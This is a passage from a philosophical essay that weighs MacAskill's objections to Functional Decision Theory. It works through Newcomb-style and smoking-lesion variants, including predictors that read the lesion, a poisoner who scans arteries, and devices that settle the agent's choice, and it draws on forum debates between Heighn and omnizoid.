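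Predictions from past behaviour are harder for FDT to classify. If the predictor looks at how the agent chose in earlier games, a CDT agent would precommit before those games, because that would change her record. So this case belongs with Newcomb's problem under the precommitment test. MacAskill groups it with the lesion, since the predictor may just look up a record without modelling anyone. But the agent's earlier choices also came from her decision function. If the earlier games were relevantly similar, FDT could treat the record as dependent on what that function returns, and recommend one box. Its advice depends on how similar the games have to be, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave open.

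MacAskill says that Abram Demski, commenting on a draft, suggested that FDT could accept two-boxing in cases like these. MacAskill replies that the theory would then lose much of its original motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation. A commenter on the published post disagreed, saying it isn't clear that one *should* take one box when the predictor uses such weak methods.

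The same commenter thought that even nationality might depend to some extent on the agent's reasoning. Suppose a tenth of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the tale partly explains how the agent chooses. When she imagines choosing differently, perhaps she should imagine the other readers doing so too. With the figures above, if a tenth of all Scots switched from one box to two, 60% would still take one box. The predictor would presumably keep filling the box for Scots, so the agent should still take both.

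### Someone who reads the lesion

MacAskill's second objection turns something like the lesion into a predictor by small steps. He imagines a physical process S that inclines people to take one box and also determines whether the opaque box contains money. If no observer is involved, FDT recommends taking both boxes, just as it recommends smoking. Suppose instead that another person looks at S, sees that it will cause someone to take one box, and puts the money in. This person is making a prediction, so MacAskill presumes that FDT now recommends taking one box. He finds it arbitrary that adding an observer should matter so much. The observer might only half understand what she is doing, and at some level of understanding FDT's recommendation would suddenly change. The same would happen if S itself gradually came to resemble a predictor.

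In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn, a pseudonymous defender of FDT, rejects MacAskill's presumption. Heighn argues that an observer who predicts by looking at S relies on a mere correlation, so the case is equivalent to the smoking lesion, with no subjunctive dependence and no change in FDT's advice. Omnizoid, the pseudonymous critic in the exchange, objected that the observer's report does depend on whether the person will take one box because of S. In *The omnizoid–Heighn FDT debate 5*, Heighn replies that the observer looks at the lesion, not the brain, but allows that one could instead assume that S reveals the agent's decision procedure.

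A commenter under omnizoid's *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra* agreed with Heighn and drew a causal diagram. In it, the lesion partly determines the agent's decision theory, which determines her choice, and the predictor looks only at the lesion. The forecast and the choice are connected, as omnizoid says, but through a common cause, the lesion, so changing what the agent's decision theory returns would not change the forecast.

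The distinction is easier to judge in a version closer to the original story. Suppose that the lesion is harmless, but a poisoner scans people's arteries and gives a fatal dose to anyone he expects to smoke. If he simply poisons everyone with the lesion, the dose depends only on the lesion and FDT recommends smoking. If he uses the scan to help work out what the person will decide, the dose depends on her reasoning and FDT recommends refraining. FDT's recommendation therefore depends on how the poisoner gets from the scan to his forecast, not simply on his presence.

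The jump that MacAskill describes is also less abrupt if the agent is unsure which method the poisoner uses. The advantage of refraining grows steadily as she becomes more confident that he models her reasoning. Her best act changes when the probability she assigns to this passes about 0.1%, as in the nationality case, and the two acts are equally good at that point. A commenter on MacAskill's post observed that every theory of expected utility has thresholds like this. CDT's advice also changes abruptly if a coin decides which of two causal structures the agent faces and someone gradually alters the coin's bias.

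This helps when the agent is uncertain between two clear cases. It doesn't help with a single poisoner whose method lies halfway between them, such as one with a crude picture of how people with the lesion tend to argue with themselves. FDT has no general method for working out how far his forecast would change if her function returned something else. The main difficulty MacAskill's examples raise is therefore where to draw the arrows. He also raises this difficulty when he asks whether there is any fact about which function a brain computes.

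### When the lesion settles the choice

A perfect lesion might seem to leave the agent nothing to decide, and several participants in the discussion of *The Smoking Lesion* took this view. One compared the lesion to a light on the agent's head that blinks red without input from her brain but makes her feel that she decided it should blink. Thinking about whether to make it blink would be pointless.

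The comparison works only if the lesion bypasses her deliberation, but another participant described a lesion that acts through deliberation. In that version, people smoke whenever they want to strongly enough, the lesion alone makes the desire strong enough, and nobody can tell by introspection whether their desire is that strong. Someone with the lesion might deliberate for days and then do what it had made inevitable. If that meant she had no real choice, then determinism would rule out every other choice, including the one in Newcomb's problem.

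A participant in the same discussion proposed a case halfway between the two problems. The predictor, which the forum usually calls Omega, first decides whether to give the agent the million. It then installs a device that influences her thoughts so that she takes one box if the money is there and both if it isn't. She still feels she is deciding normally. The participant called this case exactly the same as the smoking lesion and concluded that anyone who takes one box here should also refrain from smoking.

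A world counter has to agree, since the two possible worlds are the same as with a perfect predictor. A defender of FDT can accept the comparison and take both boxes. Omega settled the contents before arranging the choice, so they don't depend on what the agent's function returns. But an agent who wants money and reliably follows FDT would then take both boxes every time. To make her take one, the device would have to change what she wants, change how she decides, or override her decision. A lesion could influence smoking among people who follow FDT in the same three ways.

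If a perfect lesion works by changing what people want, the two-function model applies without difficulty. Suppose Fiona has the lesion but gives herself only a 50% chance of having it. Setting the function for people who like smoking to "smoke" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,500, and setting it to "refrain" is worth $500,000. She therefore smokes, as does everyone else with the lesion. Everyone without it refrains, so the correlation stays perfect.

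Yet the FDT agent's calculation includes a world that the perfect correlation excludes. To evaluate refraining, she imagines that she may have the lesion, refrain, and die anyway. But when she faces a perfect predictor, she refuses to imagine taking both boxes and finding the million. She justifies this difference by saying that the prediction would have changed along with her decision function and the lesion would not. An evidential decision theorist can reply that the stories make both worlds impossible, and that an agent who plans for one of them should explain why she may ignore the other.
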